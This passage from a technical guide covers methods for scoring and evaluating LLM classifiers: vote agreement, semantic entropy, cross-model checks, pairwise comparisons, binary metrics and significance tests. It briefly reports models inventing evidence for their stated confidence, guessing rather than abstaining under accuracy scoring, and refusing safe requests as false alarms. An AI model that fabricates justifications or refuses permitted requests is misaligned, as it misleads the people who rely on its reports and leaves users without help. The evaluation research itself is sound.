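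In practice, votes often produce even fewer distinct scores than the arithmetic allows. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models mark students' science answers "yes" or "no", and took five votes on each. All five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, four agreed in 6.1% and three in 4.5%. Averaged over the models, the AUC for separating right marks from wrong ones was 0.56, compared with 0.61 for a single stated confidence, which took a fifth of the compute. Ties explain much of the low AUC. About 74% of the marks were right, so even if every split vote had fallen on a wrong mark, the AUC could not have exceeded about 0.70.

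The votes were also worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.229 against 0.166 for stated confidence. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers converted the stated scores. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers subtracted 1 and divided by 9. This turns an 8 into 0.78 instead of 0.8, which slightly lowers overconfident scores.

### Sampling temperature and the shares

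More replies reduce the sampling error, but they don't turn a share into a probability of being correct. For a one-word answer without reasoning, the share only estimates the token probability at the chosen temperature. The two-token model in the first section, for example, would answer "Yes" in anywhere from 73% to 98% of its replies, depending on the temperature. An evaluator could measure any of these shares precisely with enough replies, but "Yes" would be equally likely to be correct in every case.

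Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this effect on wrong answers. They took 1,000 errors to which instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had given a length-normalised probability of at least 0.95, and sampled ten more answers to each question. Mistral repeated the same wrong answer 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 68% at 0.7 and 44% at 1.0. Right answers must have become less stable as well, because the AUC of agreement for separating right from wrong answers rose only from 0.51 to 0.55 over the same range. The falling rate is therefore weak evidence of growing doubt about the errors in particular.

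These figures are approximate because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,366 confident errors for the tuned Mistral model and another lists 1,630. The tables also differ on whether tuning raised or lowered the model's accuracy. The effect of temperature on the shares does not depend on those counts.

Researchers use different temperatures, commonly between 0.5 and 1.0, so a share of 0.8 in one paper may not mean the same thing in another. An evaluator should fix the temperature before collecting scores, report it, and refit any threshold or calibration if the temperature changes. Base models are a partial exception because their shares at temperature 1 are often calibrated for short answers.

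### Majority votes and semantic entropy

Voting among a model's repeated answers began as a way to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

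Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the reply's length-normalised probability. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. The share of the vote therefore contained information that the probability of a single reply did not. They used this share to choose an answer, and later researchers used it as a confidence score for that answer.

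A vote share ignores how the losing answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, takes account of all the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all meanings c.

Here p(c) is the probability of giving any answer with meaning c. Low entropy means that the model mostly gives one answer, so evaluators use −SE as the confidence score. Suppose a model gives five replies to the question of which city hosted the 1900 Olympics: "Paris", "It was Paris", "Paris, France", "Athens" and "St. Louis". The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

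SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.95.

Without grouping, the five strings are all different and the entropy is log 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five replies. With grouping, if the last reply had been "Athens" instead of "St. Louis", the entropy would be 0.67, but the vote share would still be 0.6. Entropy can therefore break some of the ties that a vote leaves, since five replies allow seven values of entropy and only five of the largest share.

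Semantic entropy loses this advantage when there are only two possible answers, as with a yes/no classifier. The smaller share is then always one minus the larger, so entropy and the vote rank cases in the same order and have the same AUC.

The example estimates p(c) by counting replies, which requires only their text. If token probabilities are available, p(c) can instead be the sum of the probabilities of the sampled replies in the group, as in Kuhn and colleagues' method. In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and grouping the two Paris replies lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. But the sampling formula printed in the paper weights every group equally, so it would give 1.20 here. An implementation should weight each group by its probability, as in the definition.

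Kuhn and colleagues group replies using a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The model's judgements matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Ten replies form 45 pairs, but each new reply has to be compared with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 replies are often enough. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed the method further in *Nature* in 2024.

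### Long texts and altered prompts

Voting doesn't work on long texts because two biographies of the same person will hardly ever match in full, and each may contain right and wrong statements. With SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, the evaluator instead samples several more texts from the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the first. If nine of ten other biographies agree with the stated birthplace and only two agree about a prize, the two sentences could get scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Once the sentences are labeled right or wrong, the evaluator can compute an AUC over them.

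*Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same kind of check to decide when a model should decline to answer. The model answers once at temperature 0 and k more times at temperature 1.0, and a judge model compares each of the k answers with the first. If fewer than half of them support it, the system abstains. This fixed threshold gives one operating point, but an evaluator who saves the share of supporting answers can vary the threshold to draw a curve. The judge is instructed to ignore any expressed uncertainty, so "it was probably Smith" counts as full support for "Smith". This simplifies the count but discards hedges, which can be informative.

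Sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt tests only whether the random draw changes the answer, while rewording the prompt also tests whether the phrasing does. *HEDGE* (2025) describes this as checking whether a reply keeps its meaning when the prompt changes in controlled ways. Rewording doesn't guarantee better ranking, as Sun and colleagues found when their paraphrases gave mixed results.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt more drastically. The model is asked for several explanations of a claim assuming it is true, and several more assuming it is false. A model that knows the capital of Australia should name Canberra under both assumptions. A second, smaller model estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and the consistency score is one minus the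 average estimate. The final confidence is the harmonic mean of this score and a certainty score, which is usually the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". For example, a certainty of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.6 give a confidence of 0.75.

On a set of scientific claims, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE from 0.235 for stated confidence to 0.129. Some of the improvement may come simply from lower scores, since the stated scores were overconfident and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. The certainty score also adds ties, because it equals 1 whenever the two most probable tokens give the same verdict. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.35 to "True", 0.33 to "true" and 0.32 to "False" therefore counts as completely certain.

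### Combining agreement with stated confidence

The model can also state its confidence in every sampled reply. The evaluator can then use both the agreement among the answers and the average stated confidence. Chen and Mueller's BSDetector was an early method that combined such signals. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), it combines agreement among samples with the model's verdict on its own answer, scored 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect".

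Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested such a mixture on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They sampled K replies, took the most common answer, and computed

agreement = (number of replies with that answer) / K,
stated = average stated confidence of those replies,
combined = λ · agreement + (1 − λ) · stated, with λ = 0.5.

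They drew ten replies to each question and estimated the results for smaller K by resampling from the ten. These are the average AUCs for separating right from wrong answers:

| | Mathematics | Science, engineering and economics | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 reply | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 replies | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 replies | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
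| Agreement, 8 replies | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 replies | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 replies | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, two replies scored with both signals did better than eight replies scored with either signal alone. A vote between two replies cannot raise accuracy, because the method keeps the answer if they agree and picks one at random if they differ. The gain over a single reply must therefore come from better scores.

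Two replies are enough because agreement and stated confidence make up for each other's weaknesses. Agreement between two replies can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties, and stated confidence breaks them. Suppose two replies agree and have an average confidence of 0.85, while for another question they disagree and the chosen reply states 0.95. With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.925 and 0.725, so the question with agreement ranks higher despite its lower stated confidence. If nearly all stated scores lie between 0.8 and 1, any weight λ on agreement above about 0.29 sorts questions first by agreement and then by stated confidence. That probably explains why Del and colleagues found almost the same AUC over a wide range of λ.

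The average pattern does not hold for every set of questions. On law questions, eight replies scored by agreement alone had an AUC of 0.668, compared with 0.654 for two replies scored by agreement and stated confidence together. Stated confidence hardly separated right from wrong answers there, so adding it helped less. Agreement among eight replies was also slightly ahead on the AIME competition problems, and stated confidence from eight replies was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These last two differences are too small to mean much.

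Returns diminish quickly. Going from two replies to eight raised the combined AUC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other two groups. Each reply requires a full chain of thought, for which the researchers allowed up to 60,000 tokens, so eight replies take about four times as much compute as two. Using an extra call to have the model reread and judge its reasoning was less effective than using it to generate another reply. The best such prompt had an AUC of 0.738 in mathematics.

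For a yes/no classifier, the evaluator can combine the two signals by converting each reply to a probability of "yes" and averaging the results. A "yes" at 0.9 and a "no" at 0.6 become 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65. The average can take many more values than a vote count and needs no λ. Del and colleagues did not test this version, and their models had at most about 30 billion parameters, so it is worth trying on labelled cases first.

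### Errors that repeat

Every score based on agreement fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such answers self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They define one as a wrong answer at temperature 0 that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples at temperature 0.5.

They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones or slightly more. So self-consistent errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

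This sets a ceiling on AUC. If a fraction f of wrong answers repeat every time, a vote gives them the maximum score, and at best they tie with the right answers. The AUC cannot exceed

(1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2.

Suppose a small model makes varying errors on 30% of questions and self-consistent errors on 5%, while a larger one makes varying errors on 10% and self-consistent errors on 5%. The fraction f of errors that are self-consistent rises from 1/7 to 1/3, and the highest possible AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.83, even though the larger model is more accurate. Drawing more samples at the same temperature can't raise this maximum.

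Tan, Sun and colleagues also tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from right answers. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low AUC for self-consistent errors mostly follows from the definition, because the test selected errors on which samples agree. Other scores also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because it means a model that repeats a mistake is often confident in it by other measures too. For example, when the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was right, the probability of "true" had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones.

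Instruction tuning probably makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. An AUC of 0.51 would be surprisingly low for ordinary trivia questions, because Tan, Sun and colleagues found that tuned models' varying errors on such questions were easy to detect. The low figure may come from a sample made up largely of confident errors. The drop from base to tuned models fits the earlier evidence that post-training concentrates probability on one answer.

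### Checking with a second model

A different model may not repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. To exploit this, Tan, Sun and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method needs open weights and labelled training data.

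Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need only text. They divide uncertainty into two parts, the disagreement among a model's own answers and the extra disagreement with other models, and add them together. In their formula the first part cancels out, which leaves

uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between this model's answers and the other models' answers.

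One study compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so the number of calls was the same. Using five models improved the AUC on average on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA's factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were small on tasks such as summarization, where good answers can differ greatly in content or style.

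A second model can be used to score an answer without generating any text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run the question and the first model's answer through a second model once and record the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Their score is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it is high when the second model assigns low probabilities to the answer's tokens. On MMLU, the average AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. On trivia questions, the first model's own probabilities were sometimes better. For instance, when Qwen-7B was used to score answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for Llama's own probabilities.

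This method needs probabilities only from the second model, so an evaluator could use an open model to check answers from a commercial model that doesn't provide them. But Gorbett and Jana tested only models with at most eight billion parameters. If the second model is much weaker than the first, it may assign low probabilities to correct answers that are outside its knowledge. Gorbett and Jana also found that methods in which the second model generates answers can reach a higher AUC, but they take ten to a hundred times as much computation per question.

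To save calls, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes consulting the second model selectively, which kept 95% of the largest possible gain with up to 28% less computation. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the rule as consulting the second model only when the first model's agreement with itself is intermediate. They object that a second opinion is most useful when the first model agrees with itself completely, and their data support this. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal disagreement, wrong answers still differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. The rule suits an evaluator who mainly wants to settle doubtful cases. An evaluator who wants to catch errors the first model repeats must also check its unanimous answers against the second model, and those may be most of the test set.

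### Asking which answer is surer

Asking a model to choose between two answers avoids the coarse numbers that models give when they rate one answer at a time. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, first had a model answer every question in a test set. They then showed it two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. Comparing every pair among 250 questions would take 31,125 calls, so they paired each question with a few others at random.

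To turn the choices into scores, they treated each question as a player in a tournament. In the Bradley–Terry model, every question i has a positive strength sᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A question with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses all the choices at once, so beating a strong question raises a question's strength more than beating a weak one.

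Elo ratings, familiar from chess, process the choices one at a time. The predicted chance that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400)),

where R is a rating. After each comparison the winner gains, and the loser gives up, a number of points proportional to how surprising the result was. With the researchers' default settings, two questions that both start at 1,000 move to 1,200 and 800 after the first comparison. A third method, TrueSkill, also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is.

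The paper's main results use the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, which it calls AUC. Its appendix also reports the area under the ROC curve, averaged here over 14 sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | One stated confidence | Sampled answers with stated confidence | Comparisons (TrueSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
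| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons were far better than a single stated confidence for Llama and somewhat better for the other four models. They were clearly better than sampling 15 replies only for Llama, and slightly worse for three models, so most of their average advantage over sampling (0.753 versus 0.741) comes from Llama. All five models date from 2023 or 2024. Reasoning models may have less to gain from comparisons because they state more informative confidence scores.

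Two further tests suggest that the prompt should include the model's answers and should not ask for an explanation. When GPT-4o saw the questions without its answers and had to pick the harder one, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 0.872 to 0.819. Asking it to explain its choice lowered the area slightly, to 0.868, because it sometimes invented evidence for its confidence. Going from 5 to 10 comparisons per question helped both models tested, GPT-4o and Llama, while going from 10 to 15 helped only Llama.

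When stated scores are nearly all tied, comparisons can restore a usable AUC because the ratings take many different values. The ratings don't measure calibration. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest-rated question in the set gets 0 and the highest gets 1, whether the model answered 30% or 95% of the questions correctly. A rating also depends on the other questions in the set, so scores from two separate test sets are not comparable unless some comparisons link the sets. A new question must be compared with questions that already have ratings.

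The same procedure could rank cases by how likely they are to belong to a class. An evaluator would show the model two X-rays and ask which is more likely to contain a fracture, much as AUC is based on comparing a positive case with a negative one. Shrivastava and colleagues tested only confidence in answers, so evaluators need to test this use separately.

### The price in calls

For a test set of 1,000 cases, the main options need roughly this many calls:

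| | Full answers | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with stated confidence | 1,000 | none |
| Two answers with stated confidence | 2,000 | none |
| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 10,000 | at least 9,000 short comparisons by a small model |
| One answer, read by a second model | 1,000 | 1,000 passes that generate no text |
| One answer, ten comparisons each | 1,000 | 10,000 prompts with one-line replies |

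A program can count ten yes/no answers without grouping them. A model that always reasons may write a long chain of thought with each one-line reply in the last row, in which case comparisons take about as much compute as sampling.

A small trial can show whether more samples are worth collecting. If an evaluator asks 100 questions twice and the two answers differ on only three, nearly all the cases will be tied under any scoring of the votes, and even ten replies per question will break few of those ties. Stated confidence, a second model or comparisons would then be a better use of the budget. If the answers differ on 30, a second reply to every case is likely to improve the ranking.

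## Reporting results without a ranking score

An evaluator may decide that a ranking score isn't worth obtaining because the extra calls cost too much, the provider hides token probabilities, or the product shows users only "yes" or "no". The evaluator can still measure a good deal from the labels alone, but the results describe one operating point rather than a ranking.

### Measures from four counts

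A yes/no evaluation gives four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The usual measures are all calculated from these counts. The last two columns show their values for a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, first on a test set where half the cases are positive and then on one where 5% are.

| Measure | Formula | 50% positive | 5% positive |
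|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.70 | 0.45 |

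The model behaves identically on both test sets. Among 1,000 cases with 5% positives, it catches 40 of the 50 positives but also flags 95 of the 950 negatives, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls too. With π for the share of positives,

F1 = 2π · se / [π · se + (1 − π)(1 − sp) + π],

which gives 0.84 at π = 0.5 and 0.43 at π = 0.05. An F1 of 0.84 in one paper and 0.43 in another may therefore come from equally good models. Accuracy goes the other way and looks slightly better on the second set, where a program that always answers "no" would score 0.95.

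F1 also has no fixed value for a useless model. Answering "yes" to everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence. That is 0.67 when half the cases are positive and 0.10 when 5% are. The Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the truth, averages 0 at any prevalence when the answers are unrelated to the truth.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for spotting medical hazards in 2,000 text messages from American Medicaid patients. Physicians found hazards in 165 of the messages, or 8.2%. One tool, a logistic regression, flagged 1,825 messages and had an F1 of 0.161, compared with 0.217 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.152 for flagging every message. The Matthews correlations, 0.061 for the regression and 0.132 for Claude, show more clearly how little the regression added.

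Sensitivity and specificity are the best figures to lead with, because a reader can use them to work out the other figures for any prevalence. Both can still change if the positives in new data are harder to recognise. Precision belongs next to them, calculated for the prevalence expected in use. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service on English and Ukrainian messages, calculates precision at prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lower confidence limit for sensitivity and the upper limit for the false-positive rate, so the resulting precision is deliberately pessimistic. For the model above, tested on 100 positives and 100 negatives, the same method lowers the precision at 5% prevalence from 0.30 to 0.18.

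### Intervals and paired tests

Those limits come from the Wilson interval, which suits proportions from small samples. For a proportion p̂ measured on n cases, it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If the model catches 80 of 100 positives, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 0.71 to 0.87. The sample size for sensitivity is the number of positives, so a test set of 1,000 cases with only 50 positives gives a wider interval at the same sensitivity, 0.67 to 0.89. Unlike the Wilson interval, the textbook interval p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) has zero width when every answer is right. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports a system that classified all fifteen of its test texts correctly. The interval for the system's accuracy is 0.80 to 1.00. Only five of the texts complied with the law,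 so the interval for specificity is 0.57 to 1.00.

To compare two models on the same cases, an evaluator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one model is right. Suppose model A gets 170 of 200 cases right and model B gets 156. Only A is right on 20 cases, and only B is right on 6. If the models were equally good, those 26 cases should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.01. A test for separate samples would give 0.07, because it doesn't account for how often the models succeed and fail on the same cases. Basu and colleagues compared sensitivities by applying McNemar's test only to the messages with hazards, and they corrected for making 78 comparisons.

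The paired test needs each model's answer to each case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o diagnose 90 growths on the eye under three conditions. It correctly classified 54 as tumours or benign growths from a written description, 63 from images, and 71 from both. The researchers had kept only the totals for each condition, so they could not run the test and drew no statistical conclusion.

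The totals are enough to put limits on the p-value of a paired test. If 54 answers were right with text alone and 71 with text and images together, at most 19 cases can have been right with text alone and wrong with both, in which case 36 were wrong with text alone and right with both. Even that least favourable split gives a p-value of about 0.03, before any correction for multiple comparisons. For images alone against both, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.30. A spreadsheet with one row per case would have given the exact values.

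De Luca and colleagues also had to choose between AUC and fixed-threshold measures. The model had to name one diagnosis, so each of the three conditions gave a single operating point. They plotted these points, reported sensitivity and specificity with Wilson intervals, and omitted AUC.

### Comparing one point with a curve

As shown earlier, yes/no answers only place AUC within wide bounds, so a language model's balanced accuracy should not go in the same column as a classifier's full AUC. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5's yes/no verdicts on arithmetic problems had an ROC area of 0.582, while its probability of "yes" had an area of 0.873. A new method with an area of 0.80 would look far better than Qwen2.5 if the table used the first figure, but clearly worse if it used the second.

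An evaluator can compare the two more fairly by plotting the language model's single point on the same axes as the classifier's curve. The evaluator finds the classifier threshold that gives the same specificity as the language model, then compares the two sensitivities. For example, the language model above has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose the classifier has an AUC of 0.90, and its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. At a specificity of 0.90, its sensitivity is 0.70. The language model is better at that specificity, even though its balanced accuracy of 0.85 is lower than the classifier's AUC.

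If the language model's point lies below the classifier's ROC curve, the classifier has a threshold with the same specificity and a higher sensitivity, so there is no reason to prefer the language model's labels on accuracy. If the point lies above the curve, the language model is better for users who want roughly that balance of errors. Someone who needs a sensitivity of 0.95 may still have to use the classifier, because the language model has no such setting.

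In Basu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a hazard flag, so the paper lists their AUC as undefined. They therefore can't be compared by AUC with XGBoost, a decision-tree classifier trained on labelled messages, which had an AUC of 0.606.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.321 | 0.863 |
| XGBoost, threshold used in the study | 0.424 | 0.724 |
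| XGBoost, specificity of at least 0.80 | 0.327 | about 0.80 |
| XGBoost, specificity of at least 0.90 | 0.133 | about 0.90 |

At GPT-5.5's specificity, GPT-5.5 was probably a better detector than XGBoost, even without any training on these messages. Its sensitivity was 0.321, while XGBoost's sensitivity at that specificity must lie between 0.133 and 0.327, and linear interpolation puts it near 0.20. XGBoost has a higher reported sensitivity, 0.424, and an AUC above GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy of 0.592, but those figures don't compare the two at the same specificity. Neither tool performed well. The researchers wanted both sensitivity and specificity to reach 0.80 before a tool could work without a physician, and no tool or combination came close.

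Human experts also usually give labels rather than scores, and researchers plot their results the same way. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* gives ROC curves only for the models whose probabilities the researchers could extract, and reports a sensitivity and a specificity for each of three human graders.

Content moderators often care more about workload than specificity, so evaluators can compare systems at the same share of cases flagged. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of comments under news articles, reports results for some models at their own cut-off and again at a threshold that flags 7.5% of comments, the same share as the human labels. At that rate, Claude Sonnet caught 38% of the toxic comments and Llama 36%. Matching requires at least one system to have an adjustable score. With two yes/no models, the evaluator can only report each model's operating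 point.

### Several prompts, several points

An evaluator can also move the operating point by changing the instructions. For example, the evaluator might tell the model to flag a message only if the violation is clear, or to flag it if there is any doubt. Each version of the prompt gives its own sensitivity and specificity.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, separates two things that such a change could affect. Discriminability, d′, measures how well the model tells the classes apart, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant it is to say "yes":

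d′ = Φ⁻¹(se) − Φ⁻¹(1 − sp)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(se) + Φ⁻¹(1 − sp)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. In this invented example, the wording changes c a great deal and d′ hardly at all:

| Instruction | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Flag violations | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
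| Flag if in any doubt | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.11 | −0.35 |

In real models, prompts seem to shift the criterion more than d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared prompts designed to make open models more or less inclined to give one answer. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, while d′ shifted reliably in only three. Changing the order of the answer options also moved the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by treating refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms.

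The second study also draws a full ROC curve for each model, using the average d′ from its prompts and assuming two equally wide bell curves. The implied AUC is Φ(d′/√2), which for a d′ of 2.12 is the 0.93 from the earlier bell-curve example. The paper states that these are not measured curves. For the invented model, joining its three points with straight lines gives a more cautious AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the middle point alone.

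If the looser prompts also flag every case that a stricter prompt flags, the number of "yes" answers for a case is a score from 0 to 3, and each of the three points corresponds to a threshold on that score. Real answers will not follow this pattern perfectly, so the evaluator should compute separate points for the number of "yes" answers.

Stating the expected share of positives in the prompt is a less dependable way to set the criterion. In *Represented but misread*, base models reacted too weakly to the stated share, while post-trained models in five of six families reacted too strongly, by an amount that depended on the wording.

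A prompt can also change how much information the model has about the task, which does more than move a threshold. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested prompts for deciding whether a paper belongs in a review. The prompts with the highest recall, over 98%, were short and left out the review's inclusion criteria. Their specificity was only 5% to 9%, so they accepted nearly every paper. The prompts with the best F1 contained the criteria and had a recall of 72% to 79% and a specificity of 60% to 66%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* varied the bias towards inclusion across six prompts and found that recall and precision tended to move in opposite directions, though the correlation was only −0.47.

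Evaluators should choose prompts on separate development data, before they see the test results, and then report every prompt they run on the test set. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.85 and the test set has 200 cases. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.89 by luck. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same cases, which makes this bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Even with separate development data, the chosen operating point will shift a little on the test set. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* set thresholds for a specificity of at least 0.80 on development data and got specificities between 0.768 and 0.795 on test data.

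### What published studies report

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, chose AUC as their main measure and used precision, recall and F1 where they had no probabilities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write an explanation and output a probability at the same time, then compared it with prompts for the original model and with a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older kind of classifier. One task was to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days:

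| | AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.660 | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.547 |
| Label only | not available | 0.202 | 0.144 | 0.338 |
| Majority of ten labels | 0.746 | 0.285 | 0.232 | 0.372 |
| CNN | 0.858 | 0.218 | 0.589 | 0.136 |
| CLSGen | 0.859 | 0.226 | 0.561 | 0.142 |

The majority vote ranks first on F1 but well behind on AUC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, since CLSGen finds only 14% of the deaths at its default of 0.5. The threshold is probably part of the explanation, but choosing one to maximise F1 on development data raised CLSGen's F1 only to 0.246. Unusable replies may also have affected the comparison, because about 6% of the majority-vote results and 13% of the single labels could not be parsed.

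The AUC is missing because of the method used. Llama-3.1-8B is an open model, so the researchers could have computed an AUC from the probabilities of its label tokens, but they did not. Fussell, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Large Language Models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes*, made the same choice with a prompted Llama 3 8B, which they compared with trained classifiers on accuracy and balanced accuracy. These measures can hide how well a classifier ranks cases. Among the trained classifiers, BERT, a small language model, had a higher AUC than a simple word-count model but a slightly lower balanced accuracy, because its threshold suited overall accuracy better.

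McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) state in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that if users see only a binary output, binary measures take precedence over AUC and the evaluator should specify the threshold in advance. This seems right even when a score exists, because a good AUC does not help a nurse who sees only the flag. The score is still worth reporting as a secondary result, because evaluators can use it to see whether a different threshold would make the product better.

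Moderation studies often report F1 without AUC. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which tested models on deciding whether videos were safe for advertisers, reports precision, recall and F1. Human reviewers had an overall F1 of 0.98 and beat the models in most cases. Precision and recall are more informative than F1 here, because the Gemini models had higher recall than precision, GPT-4o had higher precision than recall, and an advertiser may mind one kind of error much more than the other.

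### Scoring a model that may abstain

All these measures assume that the model answers every case. Many systems could instead reply "I don't know" and pass the case to a person, but the usual scoring doesn't reward this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop their 2025 argument about this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Like the training rewards described earlier, accuracy gives "I don't know" the same 0 points as a wrong answer, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average.

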